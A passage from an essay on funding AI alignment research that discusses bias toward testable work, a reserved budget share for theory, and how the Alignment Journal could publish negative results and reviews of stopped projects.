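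Theorists worry most that funding will go to whatever work has a test. Speech researchers complained of this in the 1990s, and the agents of 2026 showed a similar tendency. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used some form of training on pairs of better and worse responses. Chen and colleagues found that the agents produced more novel methods when asked, one of which worked much better in an open-ended audit and another worse.

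A funder could answer the theorists by setting aside a fixed share of its budget for work that has no agreed test and won't be stopped early. Some applicants would then call their work theory to escape the tests, but they would be less tempted if this share paid mainly for salaries and little for computing. No study has established how large the share should be.

### Where a stopped team could publish

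Researchers need to publish these reports where colleagues will read them and employers will give credit for them. The donor-funded Alignment Journal was inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its scope explicitly includes negative results, and the editors "would like more of them". They mention refutations of published work and formalization attempts that failed "for an articulable reason", a kind of paper MIRI's program could have produced.

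The journal suits failed theory much better than failed benchmarks. It rejects benchmark papers without review, as well as papers on training methods that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance. A team whose method scored badly on sycophancy would need a more general lesson to publish there, and many teams won't have one. The journal also hasn't announced any policy of accepting papers before their results are known.

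The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a public preprint before they submit, so a report would remain available even if the editors rejected it. The grant should require a preprint regardless and treat a journal article as a bonus. It could also adopt a good idea from the journal's early plans, which proposed paying reviewers and having one of them write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, at an average cost of about $3,000 a paper. At that price, a funder could buy independent reviews of all fifteen stopped projects for about $45,000.
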